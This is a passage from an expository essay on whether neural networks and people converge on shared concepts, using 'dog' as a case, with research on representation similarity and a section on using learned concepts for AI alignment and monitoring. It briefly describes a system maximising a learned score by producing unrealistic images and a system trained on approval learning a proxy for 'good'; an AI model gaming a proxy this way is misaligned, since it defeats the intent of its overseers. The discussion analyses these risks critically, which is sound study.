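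Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim about whole layers in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data and tasks, including text-only networks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They measure similarity with mutual nearest neighbours. For each picture, they list the ten others with the most similar activation vectors in each of two networks, then calculate what share of the two lists overlaps. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly did. They also compared vision networks with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and found that better language models were more similar to the vision networks.

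Huh and colleagues offer several reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias makes large networks learn the simplest solution that fits the data. However, simplicity bias can also make networks similar to one another but different from people. If a hand is the easiest cue for a tench, many networks will learn to detect hands.

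As one candidate for what networks converge on, Huh and colleagues describe a representation in which the similarity of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together in time. If a leash appears in 2 percent of all scenes but in 20 percent of scenes with a dog, the ratio is 10 and the similarity is ln 10 = 2.3. They prove that certain training methods would reach this representation from pictures or from text in an idealised world where each event has exactly one picture and one description. In a test with colours, the pixels of small photographs and the words in texts both produced roughly the layout that people perceive. For dogs the formula looks less human. It makes a dog very similar to a leash, because the two occur together, while most people would say that a dog is more like a wolf.

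John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has turned the general idea into a theory called the natural abstraction hypothesis. As *What is the "natural abstraction hypothesis"?* explains it, the hypothesis has three parts:

1. The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it.
2. People use these small summaries as their everyday concepts.
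3. Many other kinds of learner will come to use roughly the same summaries.

Someone across the street from a dog can predict nearly everything about it that matters to them from its size, its breed and whether it is growling, without knowing the position of every molecule. *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, separates the claim that learners converge from a mathematical proposal that they converge on information repeated across many parts of the world. "Beagle" would qualify, since almost any part of a beagle is evidence of the breed. The same redundancy lets BagNets label dogs from small image patches, so a learner can use it without representing the whole animal.

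Jenner, Lang and Chan prove several of the theory's results formally but criticise its progress and its relevance to alignment. Few people work on the theory; *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Most of the evidence on whether learners converge therefore comes from measurements of trained networks.

### How much networks agree

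Huh and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was at most 0.16, on a scale where identical neighbours would score 1. At that level, the two models share fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average, although unrelated networks would share only about 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

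Part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some similarity measures show a good deal of agreement by chance when two layers have thousands of units and the test has only about a thousand pictures. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

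To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, searched for the best match again, and repeated this many times. They found the level that no more than 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and counted only the part of the real score above it. If the real score is 0.5 and this level is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.17. They applied the correction to a common measure that compares the overall layout of the activation vectors. Before the correction, a language model's agreement with vision networks had a correlation of 0.86 with its ability; afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. When agreement was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which pictures are neighbours, but not on how far apart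 they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have only one other car to match, so that car is its nearest neighbour in both networks. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision network is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not explain the whole gap. But when they compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten pictures, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but arrange the members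 of each category differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that only neighbourhoods converge. For each network, the study joined all the pictures into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted how many links the trees of two networks shared. This agreement also survived the correction for chance, and was generally greater in larger networks. It was much weaker when a link counted in full only if its length was nearly the same in both networks. So networks also share part of the large-scale arrangement, but distances again differ.

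Most of this criticism concerns comparisons between networks that process pictures and networks that process text. Two networks of the same kind agree far more. In the tests by Koepke and colleagues, such pairs still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in the large collections. We can therefore expect two good vision networks to group photographs of dogs in similar ways.

Even so, the similarity may come partly from the test photographs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that activations depend on both the trained network and the test data, and that researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge to. If a test collection contains only dogs, cars and lamps, two networks could group the pictures identically even if one relies on fur and the other on faces.

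### Comparing networks with people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared networks directly with people on a task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. A network's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. They collected human answers for three kinds of comparison: pictures from broadly different categories, pictures from the same category, and pictures that test where a category's boundary lies. The table shows the percentage of cases in which networks gave the answer that most people gave. Guessing would score 33%.

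| Comparison | Networks after ordinary training | Agreement between people | After training on human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 61.9 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Within a category | 46.0–62.9 | 65.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Boundary of a category | 82.0–93.7 (classifiers and networks trained on captioned pictures) | 89.2 | up to 93.2 |

Networks do best at the category boundary, the comparison closest to deciding whether something is a dog. They do much worse at capturing how dogs relate to other things. An ordinary classifier using ViT-B, a transformer, did barely better than guessing when the categories were broadly different. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, whereas people group lizards with other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues give dogs and fish as a similar case, since both are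 animals but look very different.

Training on labels could cause this weakness. Full neural collapse would place a lizard as far from a dog as from a lemon. In line with this, DINOv2 and DINOv1, which learn from pictures without labels, had the best scores among ordinarily trained networks for broad categories and within categories.

Networks can also exceed the figure for agreement between people, because the score compares their answers with the majority's, and individual people often disagree with the majority. This happened after Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks to imitate human judgements. They first applied a linear transformation to the activations of a large vision network. The result matched 61.7 percent of human choices on a separate collection, where the estimated maximum was 66.7 percent, so much of the human arrangement was already present in the original activations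 but weighted wrongly. They then used the transformed network to generate answers for ImageNet pictures and trained other networks on those answers.

The new training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Classification from a single example improved in 32 of 40 tests, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a collection of pet images.

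The networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues name in these results are transformers, so the percentages may not hold for ResNet-50 or InceptionV1. But these two convolutional networks, like the ViT-B classifier, learned from labels without a hierarchy. A convolutional network may therefore separate dogs from everything else much as people do, yet represent very little of what people mean when they call a dog an animal.

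### Finding a concept instead of defining it

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, see a practical use for concepts that many learners share. Nobody has written a definition of "dog" that a computer could apply to pixels, yet a few photographs are enough to find a direction for a new animal in ResNet-50. If a capable network represents "harm" or "honesty" as simply, people could find the direction with a modest number of examples, then use it to monitor the network or specify its goal. Whether "dog" supports this hope depends on how similar it is to concepts like "harm" and "honesty".

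Dogs are an unusually easy case because ImageNet labels them by breed. If people had not chosen those classes, the network might not have learned to represent dogs in such detail.

Networks can find human categories without labels for them, though, as Zhou and colleagues' scene network did with beds and lamps. The DINO networks had no labels at all. *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short AI Impacts page that leaves the question open, cites a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. But people and programs play chess by the same fixed rules, and people took the photographs in every image collection, usually because something in them had a name. Huh and colleagues also concede that developers often try to build systems that resemble human thinking, which could cause convergence.

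Agreement on ordinary photographs does not show how a network will respond to unusual ones. Two networks that agree perfectly on 990 pictures and not at all on ten have an average agreement of 0.99. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) criticises existing measures because many average over large sets and reveal little about any single picture. An average over ordinary photographs would miss adversarial examples, for instance.

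Learning from human judgements helps somewhat, raising accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that networks tend to mislabel. But a monitoring system has to work on inputs that no one thought to include in the test.

A learned concept is harder to use as a goal, because a system that pursues the goal looks for inputs with the highest possible score. Olah and colleagues describe the geometry of the image that most excites their dog-head unit as "not possible". If a unit adds 2 for every snout and 1 for every eye, an ordinary dog's head scores 4, and photographs with higher scores are more likely to show a dog. But a picture with three snouts and nine eyes scores 15, so a program that maximises the score will produce a picture like that instead of a dog.

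Defenders can reply that the unit still identifies dogs correctly in photographs. A designer could also use a second model to restrict the search to realistic images, but that model may make errors too. The example therefore supports using a learned concept to sort ordinary cases much more than it supports trying to maximise it.

"Dog" may also be a poor guide to concepts that people dispute, because a network has no single human answer to match where people disagree. Dogs are visible, photographs of them are plentiful, and people nearly always agree on which animals are dogs. Huh and colleagues mention the belief in freedom of speech as something easy to write down but hard to show in a picture. Human values differ between cultures and between neighbours. Even with everyday pictures, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that agreement between people fell from 89 percent at category boundaries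 to 62 percent for broadly different categories.

One reply is that only the things people value need to be natural concepts, not the values themselves. Two people may have the same concepts of freedom and safety but weigh them differently. This reply makes the hope more plausible but less useful, because a system would still need to know how people weigh the things they value against each other.

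Examples can also pick out the wrong concept when the right one is present. If annotators label porcelain dogs as "dog", their examples fit "things that annotators call dogs" better than they fit the animal, and more labels from the same annotators will not correct this. These two concepts rarely differ for dogs, but "good" differs from "what people approve of" whenever people are mistaken or deceived, and a system trained on approval could learn "what people approve of" instead.

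### Networks without a list of features

We can find a direction for a concept only if the network represents the concept as one. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who works on sparse autoencoders, distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The writer considers the weak claim well supported but the strong one speculative, because any number of successful examples would fit both.

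The essay uses dogs to show that the idea of a simple feature is unclear. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of the breeds, and "greyhound" might be a concept of its own or a variation on "dog". A network may not have a single correct list of features that would settle these questions.

Some of what a network can do may not involve a feature. The essay discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system follows a rule that no part of it encodes. A chess program might always move its knights legally because of many small circuits, without a feature for how knights move. Similarly, hundreds of separate effects could together raise a network's scores for dog breeds whenever a dog is present. People could still detect dogs by adding up the breed probabilities, but they would find no single dog signal inside the network to monitor or change.

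For the concept "dog", the weak claim is enough, and units and fitted directions in several networks support it. But some researchers hope to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one. That plan depends on the strong claim, because a tacit ability would not appear on the list.

### When a network has a concept

If a direction responds to every dog and also to fur coats, it could be described as representing "dog" and making mistakes about coats, or as representing "dog or fur coat" and making no mistakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The responses are the same under both descriptions, so they can't show which is right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence can't either, since a thousand networks might all respond to both dogs and fur coats. The paper warns that without a criterion for what an internal state is about,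 researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. It suggests looking at how the network uses the state to perform a task.

In a network trained on breeds, this approach gives some support to describing the direction as "dog". The direction raises the scores of dog breeds, and training changes the weights whenever the network classifies a fur coat as a poodle. But if the training photographs never include fur coats, training can't correct that mistake, and the broader description that includes fur coats fits equally well. So what the direction represents depends partly on the training photographs.

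The network also makes very limited use of its dog signal. A person who recognises a dog expects it to bark, knows it was once a puppy, and may decide to cross the street, whereas a labelling network only changes a thousand label scores. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis suggests that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary from one circuit to another. On that view, a direction could match human judgements on every photograph and still be a different concept from the human one.

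The human concept may not be in one place either. In the essay collection *The Conceptual Mind*, Bradford Mahon argues that concepts are the connections between brain regions and not representations stored in any one of them. The concept of a dog would then connect how dogs look with how they sound and feel and with what people do with them. If Mahon is right, a network trained only on photographs can share at most the visual part of the concept, however closely its dog units follow what people see.
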